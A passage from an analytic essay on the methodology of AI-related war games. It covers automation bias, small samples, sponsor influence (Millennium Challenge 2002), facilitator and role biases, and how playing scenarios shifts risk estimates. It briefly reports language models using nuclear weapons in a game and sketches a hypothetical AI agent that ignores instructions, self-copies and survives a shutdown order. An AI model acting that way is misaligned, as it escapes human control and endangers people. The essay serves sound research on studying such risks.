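A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), dealt with the second problem. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It counted automation bias only when someone switched to an AI's wrong answer although the picture showed enough to get it right. The public group did this in 9 per cent of the relevant trials.

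The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, 14 per cent of the time against 23 per cent. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the 702 members of the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets had less reason to take advice because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The cadets were also not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

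These surveys are a good way to study a soldier checking a screen alone, but less useful for predicting what a cabinet would do. No colleague tells the respondent that the AI has been wrong before, and no enemy reacts to the decision. A group discussion might correct one person's misplaced trust in an AI, or spread it to the rest of the group.

The table shows the smallest true difference that each of the four studies would detect 80 per cent of the time, calculated from that study's sample size or published results.

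| Study | Independent units | Difference it could find | Interaction between players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford game | 21 teams | 61 points | Discussion within a team |
| CSIS games | 29 players at most | 52 points at best | Discussion within a room |
| SIGNAL | 425 games | 12 points | Three rivals bargain and fight |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 people | About 1 point | None |

SIGNAL shows that a war game can have both a large sample and interaction between players. Nobody has yet combined a large sample with experts who argue face to face.

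### Scarce experts and costly runs

In 2026, contributors to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, wrote that most of the self-described analytic war games they had reviewed lacked sufficient control groups and proper significance tests. They added that such small samples with so many uncontrolled variables would be unacceptable in other sciences.

The Stanford and CSIS games did better than this in some respects, since both had random assignment, a comparison group and significance tests. Their main weakness was their small size, which a significance test can't make up for. The test can also mislead readers who take "not significant" to mean "no effect". A confidence interval would have been more helpful, because a range of 43 points either way makes the uncertainty obvious.

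The same contributors recognise that war-gamers find this difficult because players differ in background and mood, the people judging results differ too, and accounting for everything would take more experiments than even a well-funded programme could run. Their own trial with AI players shows how easy it is to lose experimental control. They saw much less nuclear escalation than an earlier study had, but they had changed at least two features of that study's design and couldn't tell which one mattered.

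One response is to simplify the game. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, wants researchers to run nuclear crises with and without an AI adviser, and argues that simpler rules would allow dozens or even hundreds more runs. He compares such games to chess, where strict rules still leave much room for creativity. But simple rules save less time when the players are senior officials, because the hard part is getting them to take part. Simplifying also removes some of the detail that makes their expertise useful.

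Experts may be less scarce than these small samples suggest. RAND has run its Day After exercises hundreds of times, and about 200 runs would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The runs cover many scenarios, but RAND could vary a feature that all of them share. For example, it could include "wait for more information" among the suggested courses of action in a random half of the games, and record whether each group recommended an irreversible step within the first hour. Since the officials would already be attending, the experiment would add little work beyond assigning the games at random and recording one more item in each.

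## Where does bias enter a war game?

Suppose RAND added "wait for more information" to the options in a random half of its games. Groups with only forceful options order a strike in 16 of 20 games, and groups that can also wait order one in 8 of 20. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so the lack of an option to wait probably caused about half of the apparent aggression in the games without it. A researcher who ran only those games would have attributed all of the aggression to the players.

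Players in a war game may show a bias they would also have in office, such as trusting a familiar ally too readily, or one that the game itself created and that would not last outside it. To tell which, organisers can change a rule, a role or the facilitator, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour persists.

The test has two limits. The groups that struck even though they could have waited may have been reacting to something both versions shared, such as time pressure. And a behaviour that disappears when the rule changes may still be realistic, because real ministers also choose from lists their staff have written. If those lists leave out waiting, the version with 16 strikes may be the better guide to what a cabinet would do.

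Contributors to War on the Rocks ran a small war game in which language models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after the organisers gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers instead told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. That one line in the role sheet seems to have affected the outcome more than the new weapons did, though each version had only a few runs and no human players.

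The guide *Wargame Pathologies* divides a war game into ten elements, including objectives, rules and audience, and examines each as a possible source of faults. Seven stages are enough for most AI games.

| Stage | Bias the game may create | Change that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and question | Organisers look for an answer somebody already wants | Let a critic of the sponsor's plan write the question |
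| Scenario | A crisis at the start makes everyone look unprepared | Make some of the alarms false |
| Players | Recruits share one view of AI | Run the same game with people from outside the field |
| Roles | Players act out a stereotype | Swap roles or rewrite the role sheets |
| Play | Players act because it is their turn | Add an option to wait |
| Adjudication | The facilitator's beliefs decide the results | Change the facilitator |
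| Reporting | Dramatic moments crowd out dull ones | Give the raw record to a second analyst |

### Who wants which answer

The organisation paying for a game often hopes for a particular result, and it can get that result without cheating, through its choice of questions. If it asks ministers what they would need to stop a rogue AI, they will list things to buy. The list might be much shorter if the organisation asked what they would cut from the health budget to pay for those things.

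Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, warns game directors about their own superiors, their senior players and their sponsors. He cites research that found three conditions in nearly every case of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody in their field expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. He accepts that all three may apply to anyone with a stake in an important war game. They could easily also apply to games about AI, whose organisers often already have strong views on the subject.

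He recommends that game directors get their money from a source the sponsor doesn't control and ask the sponsor in person what the sponsor wants and why. When a sponsor's staff once told him their boss's top priority, he refused to continue until he had met the boss, who contradicted them. Such an interview can catch a misunderstanding, but it offers little protection against a sponsor who wants a particular answer.

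Sponsors can also interfere after play has begun. Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and a sponsor's representative force design changes midway through a major game, over the director's objections. The analysts lost information the sponsor needed and could not connect what happened before the changes with what happened after. He advises directors to record who ordered such a change and its likely effects, which warns readers but can't recover the lost comparison.

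### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous dispute about a sponsor's influence on a war game concerns Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command ran the game in July and August 2002 to test rapid decisive operations, a concept it had developed to win wars faster through better information and coordination. The game cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with real troops, ships and aircraft. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations.

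In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side, Blue, faced Red, a rogue commander who controlled much of a Middle Eastern country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander and described the game in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue gave him until 27 July to meet eight demands. He took the deadline to be when Blue would attack, tried twice to open talks, and then struck first.

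He had expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. His forces attacked the fleet by sea, by air and with missiles. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, says Red defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, partly with attacks launched from commercial ships.

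A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships, which carry landing forces. The control team ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the team reached its figures by working out the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

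From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One order was for Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, then switch off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough forces to take four islands, the control team scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the team scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

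The organisers defended themselves in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, said the real ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes near the coast. The software moved the simulated fleet to match, putting the ships within easy reach of Red instead of over the horizon, where the navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian aircraft and shipping. The sinking therefore made the fleet look more vulnerable than it was.

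Kernan also had the transport planes for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole game. If Red had contaminated a landing area with chemical weapons, a real commander could have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan's troops could have done neither. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar case, saying the organisers had asked Red's commander not to do things that would invalidate the experiment's data (Nextgov's *Intercepts*, 2002).

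Restarting was reasonable because thousands of troops still needed to train and the organisers had good reason to doubt the sinking. A restart need not bias a game if analysts keep the first result and treat what follows as a second run. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, Anderson and Dilegge say that the control team promised Red that the analysis would account for the earlier results, but that it did not. They also say the control team removed some of Red's capabilities each time it restored the fleet. Anderson was on the red team, so he is not a neutral witness.

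The game's leaders still reported some lessons from the sinking. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, told the same briefing that Blue's new intelligence method had failed to warn its staff of the attack. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts as ready for the next stage of approval, which would be surprising if the game had been rigged to endorse all of them.

The scripting is harder to defend. A forced surrender can give staff practice in planning a landing, but it isn't evidence that the concept works against an enemy who doesn't want to surrender. Even so, Anderson and Dilegge report that the command's deputy commander declared the concepts "validated", which prompted Van Riper to go public. Van Riper concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise. His report is more persuasive because he rated the effect of each restriction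 separately and called several minor, but he saw the game only from Red's side.

Millennium Challenge also shows that outsiders who find a problem need the power to publish it or stop the game. Anderson and Dilegge say that, after smaller trials, independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own. A rehearsal with Van Riper leading Red should have been another warning, but the organisers ignored it.

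The easiest way to settle the argument would have been to rerun the battle in simulation, with the fleet at its normal distance and its defences working. If Red had still sunk the fleet, Kernan's explanation would have been wrong.

### Scenario, players and roles

RAND's Day After games put players in an emergency, and the players then ask for emergency plans. They may well need such plans, but players will almost certainly look unprepared in a game that starts mid-crisis and gives them no plan, however good the plans in their real offices are.

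Crisis scenarios also make drastic action look wiser than it is. Suppose a government receives 20 ambiguous warnings about AI systems a year and one of them is real. If designers build games only around the real one, a minister who orders an immediate shutdown will look wise every time, but doing the same in office would also shut down 19 harmless systems a year.

Organisers could make some of the alarms false, or give some groups a finished plan, as RAND is considering for Robot Insurgency. But players who know that some alarms are false may hesitate more than they would at work, and a sponsor may not want to pay for a game in which nothing happens. No published AI war game seems to have tested whether false alarms make players' decisions more realistic.

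The choice of players can also bias the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that groups found the game Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, so most came from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 8 entirely online and none in China. Many of the people playing Chinese leaders therefore probably had no experience of Chinese politics. Existing facilitators also recruited new ones through their professional networks, so the people judging the moves may have shared the players' assumptions.

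The obvious remedy is to recruit players from different groups. In the aircraft-identification experiments, West Point cadets changed their answers less often than members of the public, so results from one group may not apply to another. This difference does not show, however, that a mixed group would be more accurate.

A more varied group of players can also have less expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their players' knowledge of AI made the games more realistic, and a random sample of the public would know less. A better comparison group would be people who understand AI but doubt that it is dangerous, such as some chip engineers and sceptical academics. Organisers should report the two groups separately, because an average could hide the disagreement they were trying to find.

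In Intelligence Rising, even American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. A game covers 10 to 14 years, so an American player may have to play a different president halfway through, while the Chinese leader can stay the same. This casts doubt on the study's observation that US elections disrupted long-term AI strategy while China's policy was generally more consistent, because some of the inconsistency may have come from players' difficulty with changing roles.

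The organisers could bring in a new player after each election. If American policy then became steadier, the role change probably caused part of the earlier instability. They could also give the new president a written programme, but then the designer's view of Republicans or Democrats would replace the player's. Recruiting people who have worked for both parties might help more, although they are harder to find.

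### What happens in the room

Players in war games have a strong bias towards action, according to War on the Rocks. When a facilitator hands out a list of measures, players who have travelled to Washington for the game are reluctant to choose none of them.

But action bias may also come from the players' training. An article from the US Marine Corps University, *Developing Self Confidence in Military Decision Making*, recommends war games because constant practice helps officers develop a "bias for action". If officers with this habit will advise the president in a real AI crisis, their action bias in a game is an important finding.

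Giving both officers and civilians the option to wait would help separate the two causes. If both groups usually wait once they can, the original list of options was the main cause. If only the officers keep acting, their training is a likely cause, although people who like acting quickly may also be more likely to join the armed forces.

The option to wait must work like any other move, so the clock should advance and new information should arrive. Otherwise, players will learn not to wait again. Players may also take the option's presence on the list as a hint that waiting is the clever choice. No study seems to have checked whether adding the option brings players' choices closer to those of real officials.

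Deference to rank is harder to classify as a bias of the game, because real cabinets defer too. Suppose six players discuss a strike on a foreign data centre. Before the discussion, four privately write "wait" and two write "strike". A retired general speaks first, and the group unanimously recommends a strike. Without the written answers, a notetaker would record six people in agreement and miss that four had changed their minds during the discussion.

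The other groups may have followed the general because he had a good argument, or because of his rank. To find out, the organisers could have him play the energy minister while a junior analyst plays the defence minister. If the other groups still follow the general, they are deferring to his real career rather than his role in the game.

Technical knowledge can have the same effect as rank. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* argues that a leader who hears only one biased adviser will probably adopt that adviser's bias, because nobody else frames the issue differently. In many AI games, one player knows far more about the technology than the others. If she says that an agent can't copy itself, the player acting as president can't check whether that's true.

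Having players write down their decisions privately before they talk takes little effort and preserves their disagreement, so organisers should do it routinely. But players who have committed themselves on paper may be less willing to change their minds, and the method makes the game less realistic, because most cabinets don't begin with a secret ballot. No published AI war game seems to compare groups that wrote first with groups that only talked.

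Players also risk very little, even when they play a president who loses Taipei. This may make them reckless, or let them take a principled stand that would end a real career. But RAND's players in the 1950s became more cautious, so low stakes don't always make players bolder. Organisers could pay players according to how well their side does, but no affordable payment would match the stakes of losing a city, and paying for results would also reward them for exploiting the rules.

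Some players also try to guess what the organisers want. Intelligence Rising exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a player who knows this can guess that teams which neglect safety will do badly. She may support a safety treaty to please the facilitator, or race recklessly to develop AI because she thinks the others want to see a disaster. It would help to use a facilitator who doesn't know the hypothesis and to ask players afterwards what they thought the organisers hoped to find, although players can't report an influence they didn't notice.

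### Judging the results and writing them up

A facilitator's opinion can change the result even when the rules are fixed. In the example of the data-centre shutdown, two facilitators following the same rule disagreed about the outcome of almost a third of the possible dice rolls. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, judged it and later wrote it up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that combining these roles pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and implicitly.

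They also say that facilitators differed slightly in how they resolved some events, including the nationalisation of a company and how safe an advanced AI system was. The safety ruling can decide whether everyone loses, so a finding that races lead to disaster might depend partly on the facilitator.

The existing games can't rule out an effect of the facilitator on the outcome. Avin facilitated 20 of them and Fox 19. Even if each had worked alone, a comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if disasters were about 45 percentage points more common in one facilitator's games than in the other's. More runs by the same people wouldn't remove a bias they share. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about repeated games between language models.

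An outside adjudicator would have no stake in the design, but she would bring her own beliefs about AI. It would be more useful for organisers to give the same written moves to several adjudicators with different views, who would rule separately, and to publish how often they disagree. This takes time, so organisers may have to do it after the game, too late to affect the players' experience. It would still show readers which results depended on the adjudicator.

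The US Naval War College also sets some odds in advance. Compton and colleagues describe forums where military and scientific experts agree on probabilities for common types of combat, which adjudicators then look up during play. The experts can base the odds for missiles on physics and test data, but for an AI system that escapes its developer they would mostly be pooling guesses, though players could at least see those guesses before the game. Compton and colleagues warn against handing such rulings to software, because people can argue with a human adjudicator but often accept a computer's answer without question.

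The report on a game can introduce further bias, especially if it relies on memory, as much of the Intelligence Rising study did. Hindsight can distort what people recall. Once the players in Robot Insurgency know that rogue AI agents carried out the attack, some may wrongly remember suspecting them from the beginning. Organisers can prevent this error by having players write down their main suspect before they learn who was responsible.

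Organisers can also register their own predictions before play. If they write that at least 15 of 20 groups will contact China before retaliating, they can't later present 9 as a success. This works well for an analytic game. An exploratory game is supposed to produce findings that nobody predicted, so organisers should mark those findings as ideas to test in another game. Registration doesn't help if the prediction is too vague to be wrong, such as "players will find coordination difficult".

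Better records would make selective reporting easier to catch. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants. Adjudicators described the same combat from several points of view and used different names for the same ships, so analysts had to reconstruct what had happened before they could interpret it. The article recommends recording the time of each decision, the player's stated reason, the result, and who wrote the entry. It bases this advice on the problems in Global 21, not on a comparison of games with and without such records.

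Full transcripts would also let critics look for moments that the organisers left out of their accounts. But officials may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read the transcripts, and some games involve secrets. The National Security Archive says that its fellow Nate Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013. Five agencies reviewed the request over eleven years, and the Pentagon then released only part of the report. For games with serving officials, outsiders can probably expect no more than a record of decisions and reasons, with names removed, within a useful time.

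## Does playing a scenario change how likely people think it is?

A minister who spends an afternoon fighting a rogue AI agent in a war game may go home thinking such an attack is more likely than she did that morning. If so, the game has changed the forecast she would give a researcher afterwards, an effect called measurement reactivity. She also takes her new belief back to work. Hardly anyone has measured this in AI war games, but psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether imagining an event makes it seem more probable.

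### Easy pictures and detailed stories

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the **availability heuristic**. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students were asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median estimate was 4.7, even though these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing".

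Picturing an event can also make it come to mind more easily. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. The students learned nothing new about the election from imagining a result, so they had no good reason to change their forecasts. Some also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

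Carroll's other experiment had a more mixed result. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. If imagining a good season had made them think the team was stronger, both forecasts should have changed.

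Imagining an event can even make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining an illness made it seem more likely when it was easy to picture and less likely when it was hard. A war game might have the same effect. If players spend an hour trying and failing to work out how software could take over a factory, they may decide that it can't happen, even though their failure shows only that they know little about factories.

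A war game also supplies a detailed story, and detail can make an event seem more likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. But an earthquake in California is only one possible cause of such a flood, so the second event can't be more probable than the first.

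Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, one group gave a probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47 per cent to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a smuggler under police investigation and asked students to rank the conclusions the police might reach by how likely they were. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When it added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did. In AI games where a person plays the AI, the character usually has goals, so players may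 find a takeover more believable than if they had only read that one might occur.

### Five likely steps

Suppose a game about the power grid has five steps:

1. A company puts an AI agent in charge of a national grid.
2. The agent starts to ignore its instructions.
3. It copies itself onto machines outside the company's control.
4. The government's shutdown order fails.
5. Much of the country loses power for a week.

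Suppose also that the first step has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and that each later step has an 80 per cent chance if the one before it has happened. The chance that the first two steps both happen is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). The chance is 51 per cent for the first three steps, 41 per cent for the first four, and 33 per cent for all five.

A player never sees the probability fall with each step. By the last round, four of the steps have already happened in the game, so for her the blackout is 80 per cent likely. If the facilitator asks her in the debrief how likely the whole story is, she may give an answer closer to 80 per cent than to 33. Tversky and Kahneman explain their own results similarly. They say people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are together.

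The 33 per cent is the probability of this story only, but a week-long blackout could also happen in other ways. If those add 10 percentage points, the probability of the blackout is 43 per cent. A player who now puts it at 40 per cent may therefore be about right, even if she overestimates how likely the story she played is.

Breaking a risk into its causes can make it seem smaller. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people gave an outcome a lower probability after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Each pathway is less likely than the outcome as a whole, and seeing the smaller numbers seems to lower people's overall estimate. Players might worry less if an organiser tells them there is a 3 per cent chance of an AI-caused blackout that starts with an accident, 2 per cent for one that starts with theft and 1 per cent for one that starts with sabotage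 than if she gives only the 6 per cent total. Playing through the accident may make them more worried, although the risk is the same.

### When the new belief is better

The two groups' answers in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the students who judged the flood alone had forgotten about earthquakes, and their estimate of 2.2 per cent was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

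An AI game could correct the same kind of neglect. Suppose the minister had never considered that an AI agent might copy itself, and gave an AI-caused national blackout a 0.1 per cent chance. After the game she says 3 per cent. The game has improved her judgement if the best available estimate is 5 per cent, but made it worse if that estimate is 0.2 per cent. So the change in her belief does not by itself show that the game biased her.

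Scenarios may also make people less confident, which is often an improvement. This is partly why companies use scenario planning, in which managers think through several futures. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to give a range around each of their forecasts, such as a company's future market share, and found that they widened their ranges after using scenarios. He suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because people find detailed stories too believable and so take seriously futures they would have ruled out through overconfidence.

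Other studies have not confirmed this. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) that Schoemaker had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did have one, and found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts after reading scenarios.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops for American transport agencies, in which shippers, planners and executives judged which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. At one workshop, held at a port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1 per cent before they used any scenarios and 81.4 per cent after they discussed several.

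The workshop's effect after a single scenario is more relevant to war games, because players in most AI games also see only one future. Each expert spent the morning on one imagined future, and 71 per cent of their judgements then changed. When an investment was useful in the assigned future, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, and when it was wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. The experts seem to have planned for the future they had just discussed, although nobody had told them it was the most likely.

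The port study compared 404 judgements of 15 investments, but these could have come from as few as 27 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of judgements suggests. The study had no control group either. In another of the workshops, the share of experts who preferred committing to specific projects over keeping their options open fell from 65 to 50 per cent after they had seen several scenarios. Organisers of AI games could also expose players to several scenarios by having them discuss other groups' endings before they leave.

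Facts may also keep imagination in check. Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, combined the two in a short online exercise about COVID-19. It changed people's intentions and their beliefs about risky behaviour, and the effects lasted at least one to three weeks. But actual risk figures were available for COVID-19, whereas the organiser of a game about AGI has none to offer.

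### What organisers of AI games have measured

CSER says one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. It also says that results from before-and-after surveys of players will appear shortly. In October 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the players' evaluations as forthcoming, and no results seem to have appeared since.

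These surveys could show whether the game achieves one of its main purposes, but the only published evidence of changed beliefs comes from the facilitators, who say they grew more concerned about an AI race while running the game. That may be because they learned how races develop, or because they pictured one so often that it came to seem normal.

Another group has not published its findings either. In December 2024, 30 students and staff at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) played a three-hour game about countries and companies competing over AI. *Age of Intelligence*, HvA's blog post about the game, says the organisers planned to interview players and report how their understanding of AI ethics had changed. Interviews held only after the game would be poor evidence of such a change.

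The closest published measurement is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

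Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
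|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed most because they had the most to learn, or because they knew fewer objections to what they heard. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But a vivid story could also make people more confident.

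The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Only about half the audience completed both surveys. Although they answered anonymously, people who had just heard Soares argue that AI could kill everyone may have felt pressure to agree. It is also unclear whether their estimates became more accurate. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a similar question, though it did not assume unimpeded development.

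A war game might have a stronger effect than an hour in a lecture hall, because players spend longer on the scenario and make the decisions themselves. But the effect might be weaker, because they know the events are made up.

### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher could test whether playing a scenario changes how likely people think it is by randomly assigning them to play a game, read an account of a completed run, or spend the same time on something unrelated. Everyone would make forecasts beforehand, immediately afterwards and three months later. If players changed their forecasts more than readers did, playing would have had an effect beyond that of the story. If readers changed theirs more than people who did neither, the story or the facts in it would have had an effect. No published study of an AI war game seems to have done this.

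In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated nine statements, including one that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, before and after reading about AI safety. Researchers could have players rate the same statements before and after a game.

Answering questions about AI may change people's views too. To allow for this, a survey on 16 possible concerns about AI by Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and decision-making tools, asked participants how worried they were in general both before and after they saw the list. The war-game experiment could test whether making the opening forecast affects later answers by having a random half of each group skip it.

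The experiment would need about 270 people in each group to detect a 6-point difference 80 per cent of the time, if people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Adjusting for the opening forecasts would reduce this number, but players in the same game influence one another, which would increase it. At ten players a game, 270 people would fill 27 games, far fewer than RAND has already run.

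To find out whether the new beliefs are more accurate, the researcher needs questions that will be answered soon, such as whether a government will order a company to withdraw an AI model within a year. She could use the **Brier score**, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a player moves from 10 to 30 per cent, the score improves from 0.81 to 0.49 if the event happens and worsens from 0.01 to 0.09 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the move lowers the average score if more than 20 per cent of the events happen. Good scores on these questions would not prove that the same players are right about extinction, and nobody could score that forecast if extinction happened.

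Games that use dice allow an easier test of bias, because nobody needs to know the right probability. Suppose a game is run 40 times, and each run ends with a roll that gives even odds of a disaster or a narrow escape. About half the groups will see a disaster, but the roll isn't evidence about real AI. If those players finish with higher estimates of AI risk than the players who escaped, the roll has biased them. Intelligence Rising already uses dice and surveys, so its organisers may be able to check this in their existing records, if they noted the odds of each roll.

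## Do war games predict what people will decide?

Simulated interaction means using what players do in a game to forecast what the real parties will do. Nearly all the evidence on whether it works comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who tried it on real disputes.

### A quarrel over a river

By 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Troops from both countries massed on the border, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two governments to talks. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) used this dispute as one of eight test cases. Green wrote a short account of it that stopped before the decision and changed the names of the countries, so that players couldn't just remember what had happened.

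Green (2002) explains his procedure in full in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Each student reads a description of one role before reading about the dispute. The order matters because people who know which side they are on interpret the facts differently. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, cites an experiment on a legal case in which pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from pairs who read them afterwards. The students then meet in character, usually for no more than an hour, and may improvise and hold private talks. When they reach a decision or run out of time, each student picks the outcome from a printed list. Those who haven't agreed pick what they think would have happened if they had carried on.

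The list for the river dispute had three outcomes: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. Nine of the ten groups ended with Syria releasing more water, which is what really happened. Of the students who only read about the dispute and predicted the outcome, 51 per cent were right.

### Role players against experts

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in each of the eight conflicts.

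| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| A manufacturer offers to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| A phone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
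| A steelmaker considers building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses demand higher pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

The role players were right in 62 per cent of 105 forecasts, while 23 game theorists were right in 31 per cent of 101. Students using their own judgement were also right in 31 per cent of 354 forecasts, hardly better than guessing. Before hearing about the research, 77 academics, students and people who deal with conflicts at work had typically expected game theorists to do better than role players, with game theorists right 50 per cent of the time and role players 40 per cent.

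Green also treated the role players' most common outcome in each conflict as a single forecast. These forecasts were right for seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' protest. The game theorists' most common answer was right for three.

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say which of the listed outcomes it pointed to. Forecasts based on the most similar case were right 46 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for experts who used only their judgement. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 per cent of the time. Somebody who knows several similar disputes well may therefore forecast about as accurately as a group of role players, at much less cost. But when a government faces its first rogue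 AI, there may be nobody who knows similar cases.

### What the interaction adds

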